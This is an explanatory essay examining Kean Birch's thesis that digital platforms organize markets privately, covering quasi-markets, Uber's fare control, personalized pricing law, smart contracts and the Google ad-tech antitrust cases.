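# Kean Birch on automated neoliberalism and platforms as privately organized markets

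## Birch's claim and the idea of a designed market

Automated neoliberalism is an order in which digital systems run the competition, pricing and contracting that people once carried out in markets. The social scientist Kean Birch proposed the term in *Automated Neoliberalism?* (2020). Digital platforms, such as Amazon and Uber, are intermediaries that connect users and collect data on them. Birch argues that platform owners now organize markets privately by deciding who may trade, on what terms and often at what price.

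Birch is a professor of science and technology studies, a field concerned with how societies and technologies shape one another. He works at York University in Toronto, where he directs the Institute for Technoscience & Society and holds the Ontario Research Chair in Science Policy. Most of his recent research, according to his York University profile, *Kean Birch*, concerns the digital economy, especially how large technology firms turn personal data into an asset. His main books on the subject are *Assetization* (2020), which he edited with Fabian Muniesa, and *Data Enclaves* (2023). He is also studying the governance and political economy of artificial intelligence.

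In everyday use, neoliberalism means the spread of markets, as governments sell public assets, cut rules and rely on competition. Birch adopts a definition that has more to do with knowledge. He defines neoliberalism as a way of organizing institutions that treats markets, or stand-ins for them, as the best means of coordination. Its core contradiction, he says, is that markets do not run by themselves. Administrators have to write the rules, settle disputes and decide who may take part. Birch argues that neoliberal thinkers tend to describe markets as if they grew naturally, while their critics describe them as an intrusion into social life. Neither group says much about the politics of organizing markets.

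The rise of large technology firms makes the puzzle harder. Birch raised this in *Disciplining The Market Or Being The Market* (2021), a seminar at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. If neoliberalism installs market competition everywhere, an age of monopolies and platforms that replace markets looks like its opposite. Birch responds by asking what neoliberals have meant by a market, and he finds at least four answers.

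### Four views of the market

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek saw the market as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance what a ton of copper is worth to everyone who might use it. People create that information by trading, and the price conveys it to buyers who know nothing else about copper. Order arises without a designer, and a state that tries to plan the outcome interrupts the process that would have produced the knowledge it needs.

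Birch reads Milton Friedman, of the Chicago school, as assuming that a "pure" market can and does exist, and that government action always distorts it. The sociologist Colin Crouch has listed what such a market would require: comparable prices, a price on everything, many buyers and sellers who deal often, perfect information and no politics in economic decisions. Birch thinks probably no market could meet all these requirements.

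Gary Becker, also at Chicago, treated society as already a market, so he had no need to create or free one. In his 1960s work on crime, everyone faces the same incentives, and anyone will break the law if the gain is large enough. This could look progressive at the time because it treated criminals as ordinary people.

Richard Posner, a legal scholar and longtime federal appeals judge, went further, arguing that if everything is a market, a court can work out what the market would have done and assign rights accordingly.

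Suppose a bakery starts its mixers at four in the morning and wakes the guests at the hotel next door. The early start is worth $500 a month to the bakery, and quiet is worth $300 a month to the hotel. If the hotel owned a right to quiet and the two could bargain at little cost, the bakery would buy that right for between $300 and $500 a month and run the mixers. A judge who follows Posner would instead estimate the two figures and give the bakery the right to make noise because its figure is larger. The mixers run either way, but under the judge's ruling the hotel hasn't agreed to the noise and receives no money unless she orders compensation.

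Birch takes his reading of Posner from S. M. Amadae's book *Prisoners of Reason*. She writes that Posner believes people "inherently consent" to whatever makes them better off, so nobody has to ask them. In the chapter *Consent* (2015), she argues that his scheme openly favors the rich because it measures how much people value a resource by their willingness and ability to pay for it. If the baker's neighbor were a bus driver in a rented room instead of the hotel, she might need her sleep far more than the baker needs an early start. But if she could spare only $50 a month, the judge would value her sleep at $50 a month.

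### From Posner to quasi-markets

Birch takes from Amadae the idea that once someone has decided what a market ought to produce, the actual market becomes unnecessary and officials can administer the result. He calls such an arrangement a quasi-market. It looks like a market, but its designer has built it to reach a chosen outcome, whatever the participants would have preferred. His examples include school vouchers, university metrics and government procurement rules.

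Birch draws on the anthropologist David Graeber to explain why designed markets need people to run them. Graeber's "iron law of liberalism" is that when governments try to interfere less in the economy, they end up with more rules and more officials and police to enforce them. A government that privatizes its water company, for instance, then needs a water regulator. A market that exists only "as if" needs administrators even more, since the parties no longer coordinate by bargaining. Birch therefore likens quasi-markets to bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber described it, a systematic and hierarchical way of handling information.

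Economists call the design of such arrangements market design, or mechanism design. In this branch of economics, they write rules of exchange to bring about a chosen result. Birch relies for its history on a book by two historians of economics, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, who also cover much of it in a chapter, *The Ghosts of Hayek in Orthodox Microeconomics*. According to the chapter, the field began with attempts to answer Hayek. Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research body first at Chicago and later at Yale, rejected his case against planning but took up his question, and came to compare plans and markets as rival systems for handling information. Around 1960, William Vickrey of Columbia University pointed out that people may lie about the information they hold when lying benefits them. He looked for auction rules that would give bidders a reason to be truthful.

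From about 1980, economists went from studying markets to making them, for electricity, financial exchanges and the placement of junior doctors in hospitals. Birch (2023) concedes in *There are no markets anymore* that the results have been uneven. Britain's sale of mobile phone spectrum raised enormous sums, while electricity deregulation in California led to serious trouble. Designers control a market's rules but can only guess how people will respond to them. This limit and the uneven record are reasons to discount one of Birch's stronger statements, that designers can create whatever market they want to achieve whatever outcome they want.

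Automation is one way to reduce the guessing. In one strand of market design, which Nik-Khah and Mirowski call the Experimentalist School, economists with backgrounds in engineering and operations research came to see a market as a "person-machine system" in which the person was the weak part. Because traders cannot solve the calculations that a complicated auction demands, the designers moved most of the calculation into the mechanism and called the result a smart market. Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for work on market design, has written that a market at digital speed requires taking people out of the middle of the process. He also expects much of what specialists now craft by hand to come as packaged software one day.

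Birch applies this reasoning to the digital economy, arguing that if unpredictable people are the problem, the designer's best solution is to automate the quasi-market altogether. His examples are platforms, prices that firms set from personal data, and self-executing contracts. He places them within technoscientific capitalism, by which he means an economy where technology and science and the pursuit of financial return shape each other so closely that one has to study them together. In his 2023 essay, Birch adds that the motive for market design has changed. Governments used it for policy ends, such as raising revenue from spectrum, but Big Tech, his term for Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, uses it to make money and has an unprecedented ability to profile the people in the market.

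Design and automation are separate, but the phrase "automated neoliberalism" conflates them. A school voucher scheme would still be a quasi-market if clerks ran it on paper, and a computer can match bids on a stock exchange without anyone having decided what a share should cost. Birch's argument is strongest where a market's owner has a result in mind and a machine delivers it.

Birch asks whether automation in such cases is doing away with markets, so that exchange between people no longer underpins the social order, and whether the system depends on people being truthful. The second question is Vickrey's old worry on a much larger scale. Firms price, rank and advertise based on what people search for, click on and say they like, and people who know this may act differently, a loop Birch calls reflexivity.

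### Posner or Hayek?

Many critics of neoliberalism base their accounts on Hayek, Friedman or Becker, but Birch thinks Posner represents it best. This choice solves his puzzle, because a firm that owns the marketplace, writes its rules and keeps rivals out is hard to explain if neoliberalism means competitive markets, but easy to explain if it means administering outcomes in the market's name. Posner's bakery example also draws attention to the person in charge, since the result depends almost entirely on who estimates the two figures and what she is willing to count.

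The history of market design gives the choice less support. Nik-Khah and Mirowski trace the field to Hayek, in whose work they find three different positions. Early on, he held that knowledge is scattered among many people and hard to collect. Later he thought that people cannot put much of what they know into words. By the end he believed that some knowledge exists only at the level of the market and that no individual has it. They argue that each position had a counterpart in a school of economics, and leading designers, including Roth, have cited Hayek in explaining their own work. Roth quotes his complaint about the "wooden insistence" of some liberals on laissez-faire. This Hayek wanted carefully made rules and had a low opinion of what individuals know, so he is much closer to the smart market than the Hayek of spontaneous order in Birch's sketch. Birch claims only an "elective affinity",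 or resemblance, between Posner's approach and market design, and the evidence does not seem to support anything more.

The comparison with a judge is inexact in other ways too. Posner's judge is a public official whose task is to maximize society's wealth, so she would have to rule against a platform that enriched its owner by less than it cost everyone else. People also still trade on most platforms. A buyer on Amazon, for example, pays a seller for goods, whereas the bakery and the hotel never made a deal. Platforms resemble judges in their power to set terms that the parties might otherwise have settled between themselves.

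Seth Lazar, the philosopher who opened the ADM+S seminar, asked Birch whether platforms really give a small group more control than earlier market designers had, if markets were always legal constructions. Birch answered that contracts are privately made law. A platform's owner writes that law in standard forms that users have very little say over, while elsewhere a state might alter the balance of power. Earlier in the discussion, Birch had noted that neoliberalism differs by region. He placed the European Union nearer to ordoliberalism, in which the state sets firm ground rules and lets firms compete within them, and North America nearer to a less state-managed Chicago style. Posner is at most a guide to the Chicago style.

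Will Davies reaches a position close to Birch's without using Posner. In a piece for the Political Economy Research Centre (PERC), which he directs, he begins with Hayek's 1945 remark that the price system is a kind of telecommunications network. Davies argues that the reverse is also true, so a slick enough network can be a market, and the state need not build or own it. The London Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and eBay are all profit-making businesses. He also notes that Chicago economists changed their minds about monopoly. In the 1950s they wanted the authorities to attack it at every turn, but by the 1970s they wanted firm evidence that a monopoly did more harm than intervention would. Davies considers this shift consistent with their principles because, on his reading, neoliberals had in effect always treated markets as platforms, though he admits that the word is an anachronism. The result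 is that most people are free to choose among the options on a screen, while a few founders have the greater freedom of deciding what those options are.

Davies's version fits the history of market design better, and it directly explains why neoliberals could accept a private monopoly. It gives less support to Birch's suggestion that exchange may be disappearing. Nasdaq is private and digital, and people still buy and sell there, so a company's ownership of a market doesn't show that the market has gone.

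Birch told the ADM+S seminar that he had used neoliberalism as an analytical concept for a good 15 years but had found it "less and less useful", and that more helpful tools were emerging. Two years later, he kept Amadae's point about design, left Posner out and stated the claim more plainly. He wrote that Big Tech firms have become "markets unto themselves", writing and enforcing the rules for their own ecosystems, shutting out potential competitors and changing the terms as they see fit. This version of the claim no longer needs a theory of neoliberalism, and it can be tested by looking at what platform owners can do.

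## Trading platforms, personal prices and smart contracts

Birch gives three cases of automation. Platforms automate supply, demand and trust. Firms use personal data to automate prices. Smart contracts would automate agreements and their enforcement. His evidence is strongest for some platforms, especially Uber, and weakest for smart contracts.

### Platforms as enclaves

Birch argues that most platforms are enclaves. People using one can deal only with other members, and only under the owner's rules. Someone who opens Uber at an airport sees the Uber drivers who are online and none of the taxis waiting outside. Supply and demand on the app therefore come only from its members, and Uber can influence both by choosing whom to admit and what to show them. Birch thinks Apple restricts its platform on purpose, as a business model, while on Amazon the restriction follows from the way the platform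 works.

Some enclaves are much easier to leave than others. The traveler can close the app and walk to the taxi rank. Switching from Apple's products to Microsoft's, or moving a company's customer records out of Salesforce, takes far more effort; both examples come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*. Platforms also tend to become more attractive as more people join, so a user who leaves a large one may find few people to deal with elsewhere.

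Birch says platforms automate trust as well. A passenger in a small town may know from experience which taxi driver is careful. On Uber she relies on the average of strangers' ratings, which the company collects and displays. She doesn't have to remember past rides, and she usually couldn't choose the same driver again anyway. "Automation" is slightly misleading here, because passengers still judge the drivers. The software averages their ratings, and the company decides what happens to a driver whose score is too low.

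Uber's control of fares is better evidence for Birch. Rilinger (2024) writes in *Algorithmic Management and the Social Order of Digital Markets* that drivers can accept or decline a ride, but can't choose the route or change the price or level of service. Uber's software uses locations, destinations, traffic and thousands of other parameters to match them with passengers. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, defended high fares by saying, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Jason Jackson replies in *An Algorithmic Bon Marché?* that Uber's market is planned by data scientists who answer to managers and shareholders.

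Kalanick was right that fares respond to how many riders and drivers turn up. Rilinger recounts how drivers have used this against the company by gathering at airports and switching off their apps together until the fare rose. But Uber decides how strongly fares respond, and a driver willing to do a $12 trip for $10 can't offer the lower fare, so drivers no longer compete with each other on price.

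It is less clear that Uber replaced a free market. Jackson points out that cities had long planned urban transport, including routes and prices, and that American taxis were often expensive, unreliable and discriminatory. In many places Uber replaced a public planner with a private one. This fits Birch's claim about private power, but not his suggestion that automation is doing away with markets.

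### Rules that owners can change

At the ADM+S seminar, Birch took further examples from a US congressional investigation of competition in digital markets, which had reported the year before. Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers and has favored its own. It can also suspend sellers, who may not understand why and then have to work to get back on the site. Facebook controlled access to its social graph, the record of who is connected to whom. Other companies that wanted to build new products with it had to accept terms that kept them from competing with Facebook, and Facebook could cut them off at any moment. Apple can remove developers from its app store for breaking its policies, and Birch said it had used its privacy policies in ways that put developers at a disadvantage.

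These examples show that many businesses depend on rules they can't influence. They are much weaker evidence that platforms automate supply and demand, because independent sellers on Amazon generally choose their own prices and the dispute over the social graph was about access. Birch also gave no figures for how often Amazon suspends sellers or how often it does so by mistake. Any marketplace has to remove some sellers, such as those who deal in counterfeits, so the complaint has to be about how Amazon decides and whether a seller can get a fair hearing.

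The owners' power rests on the standard contracts that Birch calls privately made law. Suppose a candle maker joins a marketplace and clicks to accept its terms. The terms set her fees and the conditions under which the owner may suspend her, and they send any dispute to mediation instead of a court. She had no part in writing them, and every other seller has accepted the same ones. They work much like a statute, except that she can't vote for the people who write them. Birch would like modular contracts that let users strike out clauses they dislike, such as permission to use their data forever, though he said he didn't know whether this was practical.

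Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown and the other main speaker, thought it too simple to say that platforms make and change rules as they please. She said nobody from these companies is foolish enough to tell Congress that. They present their rules as natural, or as theirs to set by right, and publish reports that make them look accountable. For example, a company may announce how many hateful posts it removed without saying how many there were.

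### Surge fares and personal prices

Birch treats dynamic pricing and price discrimination as the same thing. His examples include airline tickets that cost less in advance, medicines that cost more in the United States than elsewhere, Uber's surge fares, and redlining, in which American insurers and mortgage lenders refused to operate in certain neighborhoods. But a surge fare varies with time and place, while a personal price varies with the buyer. When a concert ends and few drivers are nearby, surge pricing raises the fare for everyone leaving. With personal pricing, two friends leaving that concert for the same address would see different fares if the company's data suggested that one of them rarely compares prices.

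Suppose a developer sells a hiking map that costs nothing to copy, and only two hikers want it. Ana would pay up to $10 and Ben up to $6. If the developer has to charge one price, she does best at $6, where both hikers buy and she takes in $12. At $10, only Ana would buy. The $6 price means Ana pays $4 less than the map is worth to her. With personal prices, the developer charges Ana $10 and Ben $6 and takes in $16. The extra $4 comes entirely from Ana, and the same two hikers get the map.

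Now suppose Ben would pay only $4. Selling to both hikers at $4 would bring in $8, so the developer charges $10 and sells only to Ana. With personal prices, she charges Ana $10 and Ben $4. Ana is no worse off, and Ben gets a map, although he gains from it only if he pays less than $4. Personal pricing can therefore take money from existing buyers or bring in new ones, depending on how much buyers differ in what they would pay.

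The developer in this example knows exactly what each hiker would pay and has no competitors. Real sellers have to guess, and most have rivals, as the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, finds the economic research limited. Studies suggest that personal pricing raises profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods improve. A 2024 study it cites, by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, found that consumers can do worse when only some firms can personalize prices than when all or none can.

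Nobody seems to know how common the practice is. The FTC calls its extent "not well understood", and in 2024 it ordered companies that help others set such prices to hand over information, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* describes the practice as increasingly prevalent. Birch's claim that algorithms can set prices this way is sound, though there is much less evidence that this has become the usual way of setting prices.

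Personal pricing is nevertheless closer than surge pricing to the Posner-style market Birch has in mind. The seller, like Posner's judge, estimates what something is worth to each person and acts on the estimate, though a buyer can still refuse the offer. A seller who sets personal prices needs to know a great deal about buyers, whereas ordinary markets, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes, coordinate people through prices without anyone having to know everything about everyone.

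A seller also gains from knowing that a buyer has nowhere else to go. In one FTC example, reported in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy statement regarding personalized pricing*, a ride-hailing company charges a user more because her phone has no rival's app on it. In another, a retailer raises its online price for someone browsing from its parking lot. Here the enclave and the personal price reinforce each other. Birch treats the two separately, which tends to obscure this connection.

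The FTC says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personal pricing. It proposes instead to treat the practice as probably unfair or deceptive when buyers expect everyone to pay the same price and the seller doesn't disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and which types of data it uses. The agency accepts that ride fares may vary between neighborhoods with supply and demand, and that insurance and credit have to reflect the individual customer. It took comments on the proposal until September 25, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

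Disclosure helps people who have an alternative. If Ana learned that her price was personal, she could look for another map, but if there were no other map, she would still pay $10. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for the FTC to go beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving consumers real control over how sellers use it.

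New York already had a disclosure law, and in June 2026 its legislature went further and voted to ban individual prices based on consumer data for certain goods and services. The ban would make New York the third state with such a prohibition, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Lawmakers did not ban digital price tags, according to the headline of Campbell (2026), *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. Shops can use these tags to change a price for everyone at once, so the legislature has in effect separated personal pricing from general price changes, which Birch combines.

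Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that by November 19 Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign the bill. The Business Council of New York State says the bill's wording would stop companies from giving certain customers discounts, which the state attorney general's office disputes. The dispute is hard to avoid, because Ben's $4 map is a discount only by comparison with Ana's $10. New York's City Council approved its own ban the same month. Legislatures can still decide what data sellers' pricing software may use.

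### Smart contracts

A smart contract is an agreement written as software that carries out its own terms. Nick Szabo, who developed the idea in the 1990s, wanted to build contract clauses into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive or practically impossible. For example, a lender that finances a car could fit a device that stops it from starting when a payment is late, and would no longer have to sue. If the parties put the agreement on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, they wouldn't need a bank to move the money either. Birch sees in this a wish for complete contracts, with a term for every eventuality, which people could make and renegotiate constantly because each one would cost little.

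The driver may be in the hospital, or her bank may have made a mistake, but the device checks only whether the money has arrived. Birch draws on Udo Pesch and Georgy Ishmaev, who argue that contract law depends on interpretation that software can't supply. Courts regard very few people as sophisticated enough to be bound by every term they sign. Birch also cites Katharina Pistor's point that a contract can be complete only if the future is knowable. When something happens that the code doesn't cover, whoever notices first can exploit the gap.

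Smart contracts can also make unequal bargains worse. Birch says that more than 99 percent of contracts are standard forms in which one side sets the terms, rather than the "meeting of the minds" Szabo described. The lender would write the code just as it now writes the form. The driver would no longer have time between a missed payment and its consequences to explain herself or find a lawyer.

These are good objections, but they weaken smart contracts as an example of automated neoliberalism. If software can't do what contract law does, it hasn't automated contracts, and Birch names no marketplace that runs on smart contracts. Szabo also hoped smart contracts would remove the intermediary, whereas a platform's owner is an intermediary with unusual power.

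Platforms provide better evidence of automatic enforcement, and they don't need a blockchain. According to Rilinger, Etsy, a marketplace for crafts and vintage goods, automatically moves a seller's goods down the rankings if she takes more than 24 hours to answer a customer. Yet Etsy also has an arbitration process for formal complaints, because some disputes can't be settled automatically.

### Has the platform replaced the market?

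When Lazar asked whether platforms change much, Cohen objected that people use the word "market" as if its meaning were obvious. For example, banks trade credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, on a platform that admits members like a club, which is quite different from what a corporation uses to outsource its cafeteria staff.

Cohen thinks platforms are superseding the market. She follows the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described how industrial capitalism turned local dealings between particular people into an abstraction called the market. Platforms, she argues, make exchange concrete again, through technical protocols and standard agreements that differ from platform to platform. She had tried to write a chapter about platforms while hardly using the word "market". Birch then gave his answer about contract, taking care to compare platforms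 with a "non-platform context" instead of a market. Later Cohen used the word herself and apologized to Lazar for having scolded him.

Lazar had asked about degree, but neither of them offered a way to measure it. Rilinger does so by comparing how much platforms restrict what users can do and how closely they police them. Besides Uber and Etsy, he looks at the classified advertising site Craigslist and at Feeding America, which receives about 300 million pounds of donated food a year and auctions it to 210 regional food banks.

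| Platform | What users can offer or ask for | How closely the platform polices them |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A few fixed choices | Closely |
| Feeding America | One sealed bid for each item | Hardly at all |
| Etsy | Almost anything its categories allow | Closely |
| Craigslist | Almost anything | Hardly at all |

Rilinger attributes the differences to the problem each platform has to solve. Uber has to match many riders and drivers within seconds, and each match affects the others, so a central computer makes the matches, which requires information in a fixed form. Two people trading a used bicycle on Craigslist need only a search box and a way to get in touch. Etsy also relies on software to match buyers with sellers, but it can't know in advance what a buyer will care about in a handmade ring, so it lets sellers write descriptions and buyers ask questions.

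Policing depends more on whether people's interests conflict. Uber's drivers want higher fares, its passengers want lower ones and the company wants its share, so Uber watches for drivers who manipulate the system. Feeding America's food banks share a goal, and its designers built no monitoring system, though food banks can take complaints to an independent panel.

Birch's account fits Uber very well. Rilinger says that competition there becomes an "as-if", which is almost exactly what Birch means by a quasi-market. Birch's account fits Craigslist badly, since the site is digital and privately owned, yet its users still find each other and haggle. Feeding America poses a different problem for the account, because its auction is tightly designed but serves the people who bid in it. A restrictive design therefore doesn't by itself show that an owner is exploiting its users.

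Rilinger's criteria describe what a designer trained in market design ought to build, and he says researchers still have to establish how far companies follow that reasoning. Some of Apple's and Amazon's rules may exist mainly because they make money, rather than to solve a matching problem.

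## Google's advertising exchange and the reliability of user data

Google's advertising business is Birch's fullest example of a market's owner writing its rules for profit. He opens his 2023 essay with a 2020 lawsuit by Texas and other American states against the company. The most striking details, including a scheme that allegedly cost publishers up to 40 percent of their revenue, come from the states' complaint, and the states have yet to prove them at trial. Courts and regulators have also made findings about Google's auctions, and some of these fit his argument better than the allegations do.

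### How Google sells an ad

Suppose someone opens an article on a newspaper's website, and the page has space for an ad. The newspaper's ad server, the software that manages its advertising space, offers the space for sale along with some information about the reader. An exchange passes the offer to buying tools, which act for advertisers. Each tool estimates what the space is worth to its clients and sends back a bid. The exchange picks a winner, and the ad appears a fraction of a second after the reader opens the article.

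Google acts for publishers through its ad server, DFP, and for advertisers through Google Ads, formerly AdWords. It also runs AdX, the exchange between them, and takes a cut of each sale. A publisher is in a similar position to a homeowner whose agent also represents many of the buyers and runs the auction. Birch points out that Google can also draw on searches, emails and smartphones to infer what a publisher's readers are likely to click on.

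Texas says Google told everyone that AdX held second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an ad space is worth $10 to a bookseller. If she bids $7 and the best rival bid is $8, she loses a space she could have had for $8. If she bids $12 and the best rival bid is $11, she wins but pays $1 more than the space is worth to her. Her bid affects only whether she wins, not what she pays, so she does best by bidding $10. Vickrey, who worked out the theory, wanted this result.

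The bids are sealed, however, so the bookseller and the newspaper both have to trust the auctioneer to tell them what the second-highest bid was. The rule gives only the bidders a reason to be honest.

### Project Bernanke

Texas alleges that Google abused this trust through a secret program, Project Bernanke, which it launched in 2013. In the complaint's example, which Birch reproduces, two advertisers using Google's buying tool bid $19 and $18 for a space, and an advertiser using a rival's tool bids $9. The $19 bid should win at a price of $18. But Google drops the $18 bid, so the next-highest bid is $9 and the publisher receives half as much.

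| | Normal auction | With Project Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| Bids that count | $19, $18 and $9 | $19 and $9 |
| Price on the exchange | $18 | $9 |
| Google's 20% fee | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Publisher receives | $14.40 | $7.20 |
| Left over if the advertiser still pays $18 | Nothing | $9 |

Neither side would notice anything odd, because the advertiser pays the second-highest bid, as Google promised, and the publisher sees a sale at $9 and cannot know about the missing bid. Birch repeats a commentator's summary that Google overcharged advertisers and underpaid publishers. On these figures, the publisher bears the whole loss, because the advertiser would have paid $18 anyway.

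According to the complaint, Google put the difference into a pool and used it to raise other bids. Suppose that on another page one of Google's advertisers bids $4 and a rival tool's client bids $5. The rival's client should win and pay $4. With money from the pool, Google could raise its advertiser's bid to $6, so that she wins at $5, and cover the extra dollar. The publisher does slightly better on this sale, receiving $4 instead of $3.20. But the rival tool loses a sale, and if this happens often, its clients have good reason to switch to Google. Under the alleged scheme, Google would therefore have taken money from publishers and spent much of it on beating competitors.

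### What courts and regulators have found

In September 2022 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the complaint's other main allegation. The states had claimed that Google secretly agreed to give Facebook advantages in its auctions, in a deal codenamed Jedi Blue, and that Facebook in return dropped plans to adopt a competing technology. Castel found "nothing inexplicable or suspicious" in the companies' reasons for the deal, according to Courthouse News' *Google must face states' antitrust claims*. He reasoned that Facebook was a big advertiser driving a hard bargain and that Google legitimately wanted its business, according to Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case*. Birch's essay, published the following year, still presents the alleged collusion as one of the lawsuit's two critical allegations and doesn't mention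 the dismissal.

Castel let most of the monopoly claims go ahead. At that stage a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible, so his ruling doesn't confirm the allegations about Project Bernanke. The case later went back to Texas, where a judge ruled in June 2025 that a jury would hear a dozen states' antitrust claims and 15 states' claims of deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). Berg (2025) reported in *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas* that a month later the court postponed the trial until the final judgment in a similar case in Virginia.

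In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in the Virginia case, brought by the US Justice Department and a group of states, that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists "First Look", "Last Look" and "Unified Pricing Rules" among the policies that strengthened the monopoly. First Look let AdX buy ad space before other exchanges could bid. Last Look let it bid after seeing the best rival offer. The pricing rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors.

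Last Look is better evidence for Birch than Project Bernanke because it doesn't depend on an unproven complaint. He explains that sealed bids matter because nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. Under Last Look, if a rival exchange offered $5 for an ad space, AdX could win it for a cent more, even if its own advertiser would have paid $8. Google was running the sale for the publisher, and only its exchange had access to the price it had to beat.

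The Justice Department asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and, if necessary, most of DFP. Fortune (2025) reported that Julia Tarver Wood, a lawyer for the department, said at the remedies trial in September 2025 that "the means to cheat are buried in computer codes and algorithms". In a brief, the department warned that rules on conduct would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats", while a sale would let "natural market forces" shape competition. The warning fits Birch's view that designed markets need administrators, but the appeal to natural forces does not, because someone has to write an exchange's auction rules whoever owns it.

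Google's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs' own economist had testified that a sale would be unnecessary if the court enforced good enough rules on conduct. They added that the plaintiffs' technical expert had admitted Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. This was a reasonable argument for letting those engineers help design the remedy, but it also means the people checking Google's compliance know less about the auctions than Google does.

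Brinkema decided on September 2, 2026 that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system for real-time bidding, and AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers. According to the Department of Justice (2026), its trial team also won promises from Google to disclose how its auctions work and to stop AdWords from bidding in a discriminatory way. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee these measures for six years, according to Montoya, though the plaintiffs had asked for 15. Montoya also reports that Brinkema thought AI might threaten the stability and growth of this kind of advertising, which counted against a sale.

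PPC Land (2026) says the order changes how the auction works but not who owns it. Critics object that Google keeps its old incentives. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies do not match the severity of the offenses. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025, has said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

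American and European authorities agree that Google ran advertising auctions in its own favor, which is the point that matters most to Birch, but they disagree about whether new rules can restrain Google while it still owns the exchange.

### Are there still markets?

Birch generalizes from the Google case using work by Salomé Viljoen, Jake Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan on "algorithmic or automated mechanism design". Unlike a government selling radio spectrum, Google runs billions of auctions and holds data on the people in them, so it has much less to guess. Viljoen and her colleagues call its method "brute force": with enough data and computing power, a company can predict how customers and competitors will act and set the rules to suit itself.

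Birch extends the idea well beyond auctions to include endless scrolling and notifications, which keep people looking at their screens, and "dark patterns", which push people into spending more than they intended. A hotel website that falsely warns that only one room is left is using a dark pattern. These designs influence behavior, but scrolling through an endless feed involves no bids, prices or sales. If everything a company designs counts as a market, it becomes hard to say what the disappearance of markets would mean.

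His argument about information is stronger, and it explains the title of his essay, *There are no markets anymore*. Birch says Big Tech is now the first to get much of the information that Hayek expected prices to convey, including who wants a product and what a particular person would pay for it. The companies store this information in their data enclaves and can use it themselves or sell it. A newspaper may know little about what its readers are worth to advertisers beyond what it learns through the company that sells its advertising space.

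Project Bernanke would illustrate this well if Texas proved its case. In the complaint's example, two advertisers were willing to pay at least $18 for an ad space, but the publisher saw a price of $9. She might reasonably have concluded that her readers were worth half as much to advertisers as they really were, and hired fewer reporters as a result.

Taken literally, though, Birch's title is wrong, and the Virginia case is good evidence against it. A court must define a market before it can find that a company has monopolized it, and Brinkema identified two such markets. She rejected a further claim, about AdWords, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that advertiser-side networks formed a distinct market, as Simpson Thacher (2025) reported. Google's conduct also suggests that a market existed, because it would have had no reason to look at rival bids, or to save up money to beat them, if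 its rivals could never have won.

Birch could reply that he means markets as a way of processing information, regardless of the legal definition. An exchange can have thousands of buyers and sellers who still learn very little from its prices. This narrower claim is defensible, but it doesn't support his conclusion that regulators will fail if they return to thinking in terms of markets. Ordinary antitrust law was enough to show that Google had acted illegally. The difficulty was in choosing a remedy, and a judge's reluctance to break up a company explains that at least as well as the absence of a market does. Making Google disclose how its auctions work may even restore some of the information that Birch says is missing.

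It is also unclear how far the lesson applies beyond Google, which is an unusually favorable case for Birch because it worked for both buyers and sellers and also ran the exchange. Muhammad Bilal, who is at York University, like Birch, wrote an admiring review of *Data Enclaves* in 2025 and praised its account of Google's advertising system as a clear demonstration of how enclaves work. But he found the book "relatively light on empirical details" beyond a few cases, such as Google and pricing on the dating app Tinder, and he wanted more about countries outside North America and Europe.

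### Can users fool the platforms?

Birch thinks reflexivity limits the companies' control because it can make their data unreliable. Birch's 2020 article gives the example of click farms, where workers use hundreds or thousands of phones and tablets to click on links, watch videos and follow accounts for paying clients. Bots do the same automatically.

Birch cites estimates that bots made up half of online traffic, and a study which found that 54 percent of paid ads were never seen by a human. These figures date from about 2018 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to traffic now. They also measure different things, since an ad at the bottom of a page can go unseen simply because a human reader doesn't scroll that far.

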